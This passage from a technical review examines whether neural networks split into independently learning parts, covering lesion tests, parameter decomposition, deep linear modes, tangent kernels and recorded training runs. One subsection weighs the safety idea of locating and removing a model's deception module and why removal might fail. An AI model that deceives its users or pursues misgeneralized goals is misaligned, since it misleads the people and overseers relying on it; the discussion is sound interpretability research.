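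Communities of up to 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, counting any prompt where a community accounts for the contribution of at least one layer. The figure drops to 8.7% when at least four layers are required, and to 3.3% when twelve are. With at most 16 neurons per community, the one-layer figure is 6.7%. Randomly shuffled communities reached about 3%, but in a separate, smaller experiment, so the comparison is rough.

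Most of the communities have simple functions. According to an automatic classification that Shilov and colleagues treat as illustrative, common phrases make up 31% of the explained prompts, suppression of particular tokens 20%, formatting 19% and grammar 15%. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, account for only 3%. The unexplained 90% of prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or the method may have missed their communities. The method uses only the last position in a prompt, and it assigns each neuron to one community per division of the graph, even if the neuron has several functions.

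These tests also don't establish a double dissociation, because they don't require that removing a community leave other abilities intact. The full "an" community passed on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an", which suggests that it has a specific job. But a community can fail on a prompt because it isn't sufficient there, and removing it might still harm performance on that prompt.

### Splitting the weights into components

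Neurons are only one candidate for a network's parts, and the tanh networks suggest that they are sometimes the wrong one. Parameter decomposition looks for the parts in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into components that add up to the whole. They build the components from simple pieces of each weight matrix,

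$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\,v_c^\top .$$

Piece $c$ reduces an input $x$ to the single number $v_c\cdot x$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. If $v_c\cdot x = 0$, removing the piece would not change the output for this input. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so several pieces can share the same neurons. An additional component contains whatever the pieces miss, so that everything sums exactly to the original matrix.

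Many decompositions add up correctly, so the method trains for further properties. Each piece should be simple, any one input should need as few pieces as possible, and the unneeded pieces should be removable in any combination. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one shifts the output by 5, so the model depends on each of them. A test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces together would miss this. Earlier versions of the method tried random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging combination, including partial removals, and train the pieces so that even this removal changes the output as little as possible.

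Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoders, which replace parts of a network with simpler functions, and they reproduced the model's behaviour with a better balance of accuracy and sparsity. In the attention layers, a piece typically spans several heads, so single heads may not be natural units either. Two pieces together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a proof of concept, the researchers used their understanding of the pieces to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

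The method assumes a form of modularity in which a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. Training rewards sparse use, so finding that each input needs few pieces is weak evidence for this assumption. Better evidence is that the network's behaviour survives the most damaging removals the search can find. The model is more than 100 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B.

### The argument from modularity to safety

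Some safety researchers hope that modules would let them inspect a network one part at a time. If a model had a distinct part for deceiving its users, they could monitor its activity or remove it without knowing how it works, just as neurologists can locate a brain function without being able to explain it. If removal also damaged useful abilities, further training might restore them. A more speculative proposal is to train a model to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour forms a part that researchers can remove.

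This requires that networks have parts that do separate work. The comparison with brains is a doubtful reason to expect such parts, because connecting distant neurons in a brain takes extra material and energy, a constraint that artificial layers don't have. Han and colleagues give a better reason, having found specialization in models whose training does not penalize wiring or energy use. The best evidence covers broad domains, such as language, and narrow habits, such as the choice of a word after "an", but none of these experiments isolated deception or the pursuit of goals.

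The parts must also correspond to the behaviour that researchers want to prevent. Deception requires language, planning and a grasp of what the other person believes, but so does honest conversation. Saha and colleagues studied a small-scale version of this problem with their overlapping tasks. When one task contained the computation of another, even the most flexible search could not separate them. A model that deceives by combining ordinary abilities may have no part whose removal stops the deception and leaves the rest intact. But deception might also need something of its own, such as a signal that triggers it, which researchers could look for.

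Removal would also have to be thorough and lasting. The redundancy in the "an" community means a function can survive the loss of its strongest neuron. Damaging the top social-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9%, so most of the ability remained. Bhandari and colleagues found that models learn about equally well in matched and random components, which suggests that further training could rebuild a deleted ability elsewhere.

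Finally, studying a part alone has to reveal what it will do in the whole network, including in situations that researchers did not test. Lesion experiments leave the rest of the network intact and measure the effect on a chosen set of inputs. Filan found that networks trained to predict rewards in the video game CoinRun had low error on test data, but represented the relevant features poorly and made bad predictions on unfamiliar scenes. Standard interpretability tools exposed these failures but did not make clear what the networks were computing. Filan sees this as a reason to develop better tools, because a system that learned its goals in the same way might competently pursue the wrong ones.

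## When learning splits into independent parts

Lesion experiments show what a part does in a trained network. Researchers can study how a part learns separately from the rest of the network only if the network's dynamics are decomposable, which depends mainly on its loss function.

### The exact condition

Divide the parameters into two groups, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent on the whole training set as the steps become very small. Under it, group A changes according to

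$$\frac{d\theta_A}{dt} = -\nabla_{\theta_A} L(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Group A follows the same path whatever group B does only if this slope never depends on $\theta_B$. Every mixed second derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_A\,\partial\theta_B$ must then be zero at every setting of the weights, which is equivalent to

$$L(\theta_A,\theta_B) = L_A(\theta_A) + L_B(\theta_B).$$

If the loss has this form, the two groups learn separately from every starting point. Mixed derivatives are the same in either order, so if A's learning doesn't depend on B's weights, B's learning doesn't depend on A's weights either.

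Zeros in the Hessian at the final minimum do not guarantee that weights learn independently, because training passes through other points where those entries may not be zero. Take the loss $\frac12w_1^2+\frac12w_2^2+w_1^2w_2^2$. At its minimum, where both weights are zero, the mixed derivative is zero. But during training $w_1$ shrinks at the rate $1+2w_2^2$, which is 1 when $w_2=0$ and 9 when $w_2=2$.

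If the loss is a sum of one term for each group and the prior treats the two groups as independent, the posterior factorizes, as it did for unconnected modules. Conversely, if the posterior factorizes under such a prior, taking its logarithm shows that the loss is such a sum. With this kind of loss, gradient flow also keeps the two groups independent across runs if their starting weights are independent.

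For SGD, the condition is stricter because the loss on each example must be a sum. Even then, the groups are independent across runs only when conditioned on the sequence of examples. Some changes to the training rule also couple groups that the loss separates. For example, if the rule limits the total length of the gradient, a large gradient in one group shrinks the step in the other.

### Two weights that share one error

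Weights can learn together even when they belong to different inputs and nothing connects them. Suppose that the target is $y=x_A$ and the model is $a\,x_A+b\,x_B$, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The right answer is $a=1$ and $b=0$. With the loss $\frac12\mathbb{E}[(y-ax_A-bx_B)^2]$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-a) - 0.5\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 0.5\,(1-a) - b .$$

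Both weights start at zero, so the error is initially $x_A$. Because $x_B$ resembles $x_A$, raising $b$ also reduces the error. The weight $b$ rises to about 0.19 at time $\ln 3\approx1.1$. By then $a$ accounts for most of the target, and $b$ then falls back to zero.

| Time | $a$, trained together | $b$, trained together | $a$, with $b$ held at 0 | $b$, with $a$ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
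| 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A researcher who trained $b$ alone would conclude that its final value is 0.5, although in the full model it is zero.

Learning does split here, but in different coordinates. The errors of the two weights are $e_A=1-a$ and $e_B=-b$. Their sum and difference obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}(e_A+e_B) = -1.5\,(e_A+e_B), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(e_A-e_B) = -0.5\,(e_A-e_B),$$

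so each decays without regard to the other, at rates 1.5 and 0.5. Directions that learn separately in this way are called modes. A linear model with squared error always has them, because its Hessian is constant and has perpendicular eigenvectors. Like the independent directions of a Gaussian posterior, modes are therefore no evidence of separate parts.

Larger networks with separate branches have the same problem. *Modality Competition* (2022) studies networks that process two kinds of input, such as pictures and sound, in separate branches and combine the results at the end. Practitioners often find that the best network with a single kind of input outperforms the joint one. The paper's explanation is that the branches compete during joint training, whereas a branch that trains alone learns the features of its input quickly.

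For any network $f$ with squared error, the coupling between parameters $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[(y-f)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}\Big].$$

The first term comes from the shared error and equals 0.5 in the example. The second term arises when one parameter changes how the other affects the output, as when weights in successive layers multiply. Each known case in which learning splits needs a way to deal with both terms.

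### Modes of deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear activation function. With one hidden layer, its output is $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same output, but the network's learning is nonlinear because its weights are multiplied together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found initial weights from which such a network learns in independent modes.

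*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs then contains everything the network can learn, and its singular value decomposition splits it into modes. Mode $\alpha$ links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with strength $s_\alpha$. In the paper's example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree.

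Let the vector $a^\alpha$ contain the weights from input pattern $\alpha$ to the hidden neurons, and $b^\alpha$ the weights from the hidden neurons to output pattern $\alpha$. Gradient flow gives

$$\tau\frac{da^\alpha}{dt} = (s_\alpha - a^\alpha\!\cdot b^\alpha)\,b^\alpha \;-\; \sum_{\gamma\ne\alpha}(a^\alpha\!\cdot b^\gamma)\,b^\gamma ,$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale, and a matching equation holds for $b^\alpha$. In the first term, the two layers of one mode strengthen each other until their product reaches $s_\alpha$. The sum describes competition between modes for the hidden neurons. It is zero if each mode starts along its own direction in the hidden layer and all these directions are perpendicular. Such a network never leaves this arrangement, so its modes never interact. The loss is still not a sum of one term per mode, and from other starting points the modes do affect one another.

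If a mode's two layers also start with equal strength, their product $u$ obeys $\tau\,du/dt=2u(s-u)$, with the solution

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

The curve stays near its small starting value $u_0$ for a long time and then rises quickly. With $u_0=0.001$ and $\tau=1$, a mode of strength 2 is 92% learned at time 2.5, while a mode of strength 1 is only 13% learned. A network without a hidden layer learns all modes at the same rate. The weak mode would follow exactly the same curve if the strong one did not exist, although the stages could look as if the weak mode had to wait for the strong one.

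Real networks do not start in this special arrangement. In simulations that started from small random weights, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was a good approximation, although competition delayed learning somewhat. A network with the nonlinear activation function tanh behaved similarly, but they warn that this probably depends on the task.

The modes also do not correspond to neurons. The 2018 paper shows that the data determine the hidden representation only up to a rotation, so each mode can be spread over the whole layer. If there are fewer hidden neurons than modes, the modes cannot all have perpendicular directions. A network with one hidden neuron, trained on data with modes of strength 2 and 1, ends up with only the stronger mode, although it would have learned the weaker one if the stronger had been absent.

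Correlated inputs can also break the separation. If we add a second layer to the two-weight example, the output becomes $u(w_Ax_A+w_Bx_B)$, and the effective coefficients become $uw_A$ and $uw_B$. Their sum and difference both contain $u$, so progress on one mode changes how fast the other learns. The modes of the one-layer model are therefore no longer independent in the two-layer model, even though both models compute the same functions.

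With ReLU neurons, learning one mode can also change which neurons are active on which examples, and therefore what the network learns the other modes from. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the theory to ReLU networks whose features change. It builds models of these networks out of linear modules.

### Modules that learn separately but do not specialize

Separate learning does not ensure that a module learns the right thing. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory of deep linear networks to a family of tasks that a network could learn either by a general rule or by memorizing. In a small version, eight objects differ in three binary features, such as large or small. The network receives these features and a position code, which has a separate input for each object. Some required outputs depend only on the features, and others are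 labels unique to each object.

If a network used only the features for the first kind of output, three randomly chosen objects would determine the whole rule with a probability of 57%, and four would do so with a probability of 91%. A network that used the position code would need to see all eight.

Jarvis and colleagues prove that for every data set in the family, an ordinary network with one hidden layer mixes the two. One mode links both kinds of input to both kinds of output, so learning the rule also strengthens the links from the position code.

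They then gave each kind of output its own hidden layer, while both modules still received all the inputs. The squared errors on separate outputs add, and the modules share no weights, so the exact condition for separate learning holds. But the module for the rule still relies partly on the position code. With three binary features and three copies of the position code, their equations imply that 3/11 (27%) of the module's correct answer comes from the code. Dividing the inputs as well solves the problem, but the designer has to know the correct division in advance, because the module will use any part of the position code that reaches it.

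An experiment with nonlinear networks supports part of this. Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side and trained convolutional networks to report both the individual digits and the whole number, with a separate label for each number from 0 to 999. In an ordinary network, the error on the digits could not converge until the error on the whole numbers was low. A network with two parallel branches, one for each kind of label, did not have this limitation, and only its digit branch generalized well to new pictures. Both branches received the whole picture, so dividing the outputs was enough to improve generalization here, even though in the linear theory it does not make a module fully specialized.

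### Fixed features

In the lazy regime, a network of any depth learns in independent modes if the loss is squared error. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, replace the network by its first-order approximation around the starting weights. This removes the second term of the coupling formula, because the output becomes linear in the parameters. The vector $r$ of errors on the training examples then obeys

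$$r(t) = e^{-\eta\Theta t}\,r(0), \qquad \Theta_{kl} = \nabla_\theta f(x_k)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_l),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The matrix $\Theta$, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a step that corrects the output on one example changes the output on another. Along an eigenvector of $\Theta$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$, the error decays at rate $\eta\kappa$, whatever happens along the other eigenvectors.

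These modes are patterns over examples. Suppose two training examples have targets 1 and 0, $\Theta$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and $\eta=1$. If both outputs start at zero, they obey the same equations as $a$ and $b$ in the two-weight example. The output on the second example rises to 0.19 before returning to zero, because training on the first example also changes the output on the second.

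As Lee and colleagues explain, each weight moves by a vanishing amount as the network's width grows, although together the weights change the output. Any fixed number of weights therefore stay as independent of each other as they were at the start of training, even if the things the network learns are strongly coupled.

Lee and colleagues prove that the difference between the outputs of a real network of width $n$ and its linear approximation stays of order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout training. Their proof requires squared error, a small enough learning rate and a limiting $\Theta$ with no zero eigenvalues. The approximation also closely matched the training of a residual network with 1,024 channels on the full CIFAR-10 data set. The mismatch shrinks with width and grows with the number of examples. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may be far from the regime where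 the approximation holds.

*Weak Correlations as the Underlying Principle for Linearization of Gradient-Based Learning Systems* (Shem-Ur, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for small learning rates, this linear behaviour is equivalent to weak correlations between the first and higher derivatives of the network's output at the start of training. Roughly, the output curves very little in the directions training pushes the weights. These correlations are between lists of derivatives over the parameters of one network with fixed weights, not across runs, so a weak correlation does not mean that the parameters are independent.

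When features change, $\Theta$ changes too. Its eigenvectors can rotate, which transfers error between modes, and the rate of each mode can depend on what the others have learned. Shem-Ur and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary finite networks learned real data better than their lazy counterparts, so the lazy regime, which has the simplest dynamics, may not matter most in practice.

### Cross-entropy couples even fixed features

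Cross-entropy couples the weights even in a linear model, because the factor $p(1-p)$ in its Hessian depends on all of them. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and both weights are 1. When the inputs agree, $p(1-p)$ is 0.105, and when they disagree, it is 0.25. The mixed derivative of the loss is therefore $\frac12(0.105)-\frac12(0.25)\approx-0.07$, whereas with squared error it would be zero.

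This can prevent a network from learning useful features, a problem called gradient starvation. Once one feature classifies an example correctly, the example produces almost no gradient, so the network can no longer learn other features from it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment with brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats. The network used only brightness to tell them apart.

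*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses the effect for fixed features, with weight decay and two classes. It finds that an approximate version of the equations separates and has an exact solution if all features have the same strength, or if each feature belongs to a single training example. If two features of different strength overlap slightly in the examples they affect, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

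The paper proposes replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs. Its equations reformulate the problem with one variable per training example, and under this penalty each variable evolves independently of the others. Gradient descent on the weights themselves still couples the examples through $\Theta$. In the paper's two-dimensional test problem, the penalty led the network to use both features, which weight decay and dropout had failed to do.

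### One expert per parameter

Another way of dividing a network assigns a separate classifier to each parameter. Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024), in *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, start from a network with weights $W^{(0)}$ and change each weight by a small amount $\Delta w_i$. If $z$ is the sum of the absolute changes, then to first order

$$p(y\mid x) \approx \sum_i \frac{|\Delta w_i|}{z}\;p_i(y\mid x), \qquad p_i = p_0\Big(1+z\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta w_i)\,\frac{\partial\log p_0}{\partial w_i}\Big),$$

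where $p_0$ is the prediction of the original network. Each $p_i$ is a valid probability distribution over the labels, provided that $z$ is small enough. The network is thus a weighted average of as many classifiers, or experts, as it has parameters.

In the lazy regime, the experts stay fixed and only their weights in the average change. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the correct label, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Benjamin and colleagues show that this update is close to SGD with one example at a time. The final weights don't depend on the order of the examples, so an ideal network of this kind would not forget old tasks when it learned new ones.

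Before rescaling, each expert's weight depends only on its own predictions, so the experts learn separately. Rescaling divides every weight by the same total, and this is the only way one expert affects another's weight. Suppose two experts each start with a weight of 0.5 and assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct label. After rescaling, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33. If the first expert had also assigned 0.3, the second expert's weight would have stayed at 0.5.

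However, this separation depends on evaluating every gradient at the original weights, so that the update uses the original network's error on each example. Ordinary SGD instead uses the current error, which depends on all the parameters.

When Benjamin and colleagues trained a finite network using the gradients from its starting point, performance deteriorated quickly as the real gradients drifted from these initial values. The method works with current gradients, but each parameter's expert then becomes a different classifier over the course of training, so its weight no longer summarizes how well a fixed expert did on past data.

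The experts are not statistically independent either. Benjamin and colleagues point out that weighting experts by Bayes' rule is optimal only if they are independent, and that shared data and the network's architecture make them dependent. They also found that wider networks forget less under SGD, as their theory predicts. This supports the idea that the experts change less in wide networks, but it doesn't show that parameters learn separately.

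### Why independent neurons do not make independent groups

Under propagation of chaos, neurons still affect each other's learning through the shared error $y-g_t(x)$. If we know the output $g_t$ throughout training, we need only a neuron's starting weights to predict how it will learn. Removing that one neuron has no noticeable effect on $g_t$, but removing a large group changes the error, so every remaining neuron learns differently.

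This is exact in the averaging example, where every neuron receives the push $y-m$. Let the neurons start around 0 and let $y=3$. If we remove a share of the neurons before training but still divide the output by the original $N$, the remaining neurons must make up for the missing ones.

| Share of neurons removed | Average of the remaining neurons after training | Prediction with the background held fixed |
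|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.003 | 3 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 |

The fixed-background prediction is nearly perfect for removing one neuron and off by a factor of two for removing half the network. The neurons are asymptotically independent in all three cases, because removing some of them creates a new background, and the remaining neurons are again independent given that background.

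Changing a group of neurons has a similar effect. Without the change, all the neurons would end around 3. If half of them start around 2 instead of 0, that half ends around 4 and the rest end around 2. Doing the same to one neuron in a thousand shifts each of the others by only 0.002. In the coupling formula, one neuron's influence on another is of order $1/N$ in mean-field time, but the size of a group that makes up a fixed share of the layer is proportional to $N$, so the group's total influence does not shrink as the network widens.

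Independence concerns what one can infer from observing a neuron while the background stays unchanged, but removing a group is an intervention that changes the background. In deep networks, this can also change the similarity matrices of activations and gradients, so the original network's recorded errors would not be enough to predict the result.

Replacing a group of neurons in a one-layer network doesn't change how the other neurons learn if the new group contributes the same amount to the output at every moment. The group affects the other neurons only through this contribution. In a wide network, new neurons drawn from the same starting distribution nearly match the original group's contribution.

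Removing a group without affecting the others requires more than independence. In a one-layer network with squared error, one group can be removed without affecting another if the two feed separate outputs, or if they consist of ReLU neurons and no example activates neurons in both. In the second case, each group receives gradients only from examples on which the other contributes nothing. But training can change which examples activate a neuron, so this must hold throughout training, which a researcher can check only by recording the run.

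## What recorded training runs show

Researchers have tried to break recorded training runs into simpler pieces, such as directions in weight space or successive stages. Some have interfered with one component during training to see whether the others still form. This is the most direct test of whether a network's dynamics can be decomposed.

### How final weights depend on initial weights

Two researchers at EleutherAI, Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, treat a whole training run as a function that turns initial weights into final ones. Its derivative is the training Jacobian,

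$$J = \frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial\theta_0}.$$

The entry $J_{ij}$ is the change in final weight $i$ per unit of a small change in initial weight $j$. If two groups of parameters learn separately, every entry that links them is zero.

They computed $J$ for a network with 64 hidden neurons and 4,810 parameters, trained on small images of handwritten digits. The singular value decomposition of $J$ gives a set of perpendicular directions in weight space and the factor by which training stretches or shrinks a small change along each.

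| Singular value | Approximate number | Effect of training on a small initial change |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1, some by orders of magnitude | 500 | Amplifies it |
| Very close to 1 | 3,000 | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Below 1 | 750 | Partly cancels it |

Belrose and Scherlis call the directions in the middle row the bulk. When they shifted the initial weights along one of these directions by 0.001 to 1,000, the final weights shifted by almost exactly the same amount along that direction and very little in others. Along the most amplified direction, the final shift stopped being proportional to the initial shift once the initial shift reached a size somewhere between 0.1 and 1.

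The bulk depends largely on the training data. For example, a weight from a pixel that is blank in every training picture receives no gradient, so it keeps its initial value. Moving the trained weights along the bulk had almost no effect on predictions for new digits, but it affected predictions for white noise about as much as moving them in other directions did. A network trained on white noise had almost no bulk. New initial weights or shuffled labels changed the bulk only moderately.

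The network also learned about as well when Belrose and Scherlis prevented its weights from moving along these bulk directions. When they allowed movement only in the directions with singular values closest to 1, training failed unless they included about 4,000 of them.

It would be a mistake to conclude that parameters are mostly independent because most singular values are close to 1. Suppose we add independent noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$ to each initial weight. For small $\varepsilon$, the final weights have covariance

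$$\varepsilon^2 JJ^\top .$$

In the earlier averaging example, $J$ has $N-1$ singular values of 1 and one of 0, because training changes only the average, and the final weights are almost uncorrelated in a wide network. But amplifying a single direction can make all the parameters dependent. If one of 4,810 singular values is 100, the other singular values are all 1, and the amplified direction involves every weight equally, then any two final weights have a correlation of 0.68.

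The calculation applies to small changes around one set of initial weights, so it doesn't give the correlations between runs that start from entirely different weights. Belrose and Scherlis also found that most singular values were close to 1 in a convolutional network with 61,706 parameters, but had not yet computed the corresponding directions.

### Reducing each checkpoint to a few numbers

A different approach is to summarize the whole network at each checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduces each checkpoint to 14 metrics, such as the norm, mean and variance of the weights, and fits a hidden Markov model to them. In this model, a run passes through a small number of unobserved states. Each state has its own Gaussian distribution of metrics, and the next state depends only on the current one.

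Researchers trained 40 networks with different random seeds on each task. One task was addition modulo 113, where a small transformer first memorizes the training examples and only later learns to add new pairs of numbers. All the runs began in the same state but left it in different ways.

| Next state | Runs | Drop in weight norm (standard deviations) | Average epoch of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
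| State 3, where the loss is low | 2 | 1.68 | 1,810 |
| State 2 | 34 | 0.59 | 2,950 |
| State 5 | 4 | 2.08 | 5,450 |

The fastest runs had an intermediate drop in weight norm. Hu and colleagues call states 2 and 5 detours because some runs skip them and runs that spend longer in them converge later.

Across runs, the share of checkpoints in each state explained 98% of the variation in convergence time for modular addition. It explained less than 10% for ordinary image classifiers, where every run passed through the same states in the same order. The shares cover the whole run, so a run that reaches the low-loss state late necessarily spends less time there, which makes the 98% less impressive. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not a forecast from early training.

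The forks depended on how the networks were trained. Adding layer normalization, which keeps activations on a similar scale, and using smaller batches made training on modular addition converge about 30 times faster, and all runs then followed one path. Removing normalization and the connections that skip layers from an image classifier made some runs take a detour. Those runs needed 7,260 steps on average, compared with 3,530 for the runs that took the faster path.

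A few metrics are probably not enough to predict how training will continue. The current weights, the optimizer's stored values and the next examples completely determine the next training step, so if we know the full state, we don't need the run's history. This may not be true if we know only a summary of the state. For example, suppose we take a trained image classifier and randomly reassign each input pixel's weights to another pixel. The norm, mean, variance and singular values of the weight matrix stay the same, but the network no longer recognizes the pictures and has to learn again.

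Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory also requires more than the present collective state, because it uses similarities between a layer's activity at all pairs of times. Hu and colleagues list as a limitation their method's assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. Their image classifiers without normalization could be used to test this assumption, because a run can leave the initial state and return to it. If runs that return behave differently from runs that have never left, the states omit something important.

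The hidden Markov model assumes that metrics from different checkpoints are independent given the sequence of states. It does not describe how pairs of weights at the same checkpoint are related, so even a perfect model of this kind would not establish that weights are independent given the state.

### Path dependence

How much of the training history we need depends on whether early events still affect the final network. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay for AI safety researchers, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. One such detail is the order in which a network learns features. Suppose feature A makes C easier to learn, B makes D easier, and a network can have only one of C and D. Whether it learns A or B first may then determine whether it ends up with C or D. But if a later component replaces whichever one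 it learned, the early order doesn't affect the final network.

A training history can be too coarse, as in the earlier example where the output is the square of the neurons' average $m$ and the target is 1. Without a prior, gradient descent takes $m$ to 1 if it starts above zero and to −1 if it starts below. Moving $m$ from 0.01 to −0.01 at the start therefore changes its final value from 1 to −1, but a shift of the same size at the end has no lasting effect.

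Suppose we record the loss at every step. Two runs that start at $m=0.01$ and $m=-0.01$ have the same loss curve, because the loss depends only on $m^2$. If the starting weights are independent and standard normal, the final weights of two neurons in a wide network have a correlation of about 1/2 even given the full loss curve. If we also condition on the sign of $m$, which is one more bit of information, the correlation is close to zero.

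The essay distinguishes two kinds of predictability. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may predict how that run will end, and the result of one run may predict the result of another. In its example, the sign of $m$ halfway through training predicts its final sign perfectly, but the final sign in one run gives no information about the sign in the next. The essay mostly leaves it to experiments to determine how path-dependent real training is.

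### Modes of recorded updates

*Mode Dynamics*, a 2026 preprint by Honarvar, looks for directions in which many weights move together during training. Let $v_t$ be the change in all the weights between checkpoints $t$ and $t+1$. A singular value decomposition of the recorded changes gives

$$v_t = \sum_k a_{k,t}\,u_k ,$$

where each mode $u_k$ is a fixed direction and its amplitude $a_{k,t}$ varies over time. To find how mode $k$ affects the outputs at time $t$, Honarvar multiplies $a_{k,t}$ by the derivative of the outputs along $u_k$.

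A few modes were often enough to reconstruct how the outputs changed. In 15 small networks that learned a sine curve, ten modes explained 99.8% of the variation in the output change accumulated by epoch 20,000. Random sets of directions reconstructed the change poorly.

The results for a language model were more mixed. Honarvar used 51 public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which give 50 modes. The best 20 explained 96.7% of the variation in how the model's next-token scores had changed on new text. However, the reconstruction's highest-scoring token never matched the trained model's. The 96.7% figure covers the scores of all 50,304 possible tokens, while a match depends only on which token scores highest.

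All 50 modes together explained essentially none of the variation when their effects were measured only at the initial weights. Honarvar calls this path dependence, meaning that a mode's effect on the outputs changes as the weights move. This sense is narrower than the essay's because it does not involve comparing different possible runs.

Any singular value decomposition produces perpendicular modes whose amplitudes are uncorrelated over the recorded steps, so these properties are not evidence that the modes learn independently. The method can also miss modes that do learn independently. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the sum and difference of the errors decay separately. If we record that run at short, regular intervals, the leading mode accounts for 95% of the squared motion but is 28 degrees away from the nearer of the two directions that learn separately. The method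 mixes these directions because both move fastest at the start.

To test whether learning needs the leading modes, Honarvar trained small transformers to find an earlier copy of a token and predict the token that followed it. Each network trained on 864 sequences and was tested on 216 new ones. Honarvar used a first run to identify the modes, then started a second run from the same weights as the first and removed the leading modes from every gradient, so the weights could not move along them.

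One control removed other modes with a similar amount of motion but less effect on the outputs. The other shuffled each leading mode's entries within each block of weights and flipped some of their signs, which preserved the mode's size but changed which weights moved together. The table gives accuracy on new sequences after 7,000 steps, averaged over five seeds.

| Directions removed | One | Three | Five |
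|---|---|---|---|
| Leading modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Other modes with similar motion | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Rearranged leading modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Networks with nothing removed reached 95.7%. Guessing among the three other tokens in the sequence would give 33%, so the networks without the leading modes had learned little that helped on new sequences. The controls make it unlikely that removing a few arbitrary directions would have the same effect. But removing five modes did less damage than removing one. The runs also stopped at 10,000 steps, so these networks might have learned with more training.

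This is good evidence that the leading modes matter in this task, but it does not show that they are separate units of learning. In the two-weight example, preventing motion along the leading mode would leave 95% of the initial loss, even though that mode mixes two directions that learn separately. A more informative test would compare the remaining modes in both runs. If they followed the same course with and without the leading modes, that would be evidence that the dynamics are decomposable.

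Honarvar's modes also can't be used to predict a run, because computing them requires the whole recording. Any recorded run can be written exactly as a sum of such modes, however strongly its parts interacted. For the dynamics to be decomposable, it must be possible to predict one part without knowing how the others will develop.

### Learning one computation at a time

Instead of directions in weight space, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, use computations as their units. A quantum, in their terminology, is a reusable computation that a network acquires suddenly and that each input either needs or doesn't need. Given the set $I$ of quanta that a network already has, they estimate the time it takes to acquire another quantum $q$ as

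$$T_q(I) \approx \frac{d_q(I)}{\eta\,p_q\,s_q(I)} .$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of examples that need $q$, $d_q$ is how far the weights must move to build it, $s_q$ is the average gradient in that direction on the examples that need it, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. All else being equal, a computation that 10% of examples need takes ten times as long to learn as one that all examples need. Other quanta can shorten this time. For example, a network that can already square a number may learn to compute $x^8$ more easily by squaring three times.

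One network was trained on 64 tasks, each requiring it to determine whether the number of 1s among certain bits was odd or even. It learned each task abruptly, but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. It tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

When some tasks built on others, the order in which the network learned them depended on how often each kind appeared in the data. If composite tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the simpler tasks they contained, the network learned the simpler ones first. If they appeared five times as often, it learned most of the composite tasks first. One computation may therefore be a useful step towards another without being necessary for it.

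Minniti and colleagues then looked for quanta in a transformer that they trained to write numbers in English words, using 300 examples. For each layer, they measured how much each training update helped each prediction. They approximated these measurements by a sum of terms, each combining a list of the predictions it affects with a curve over time. This gave 13 candidate quanta. A smaller model built from them chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time when given the correct preceding words.

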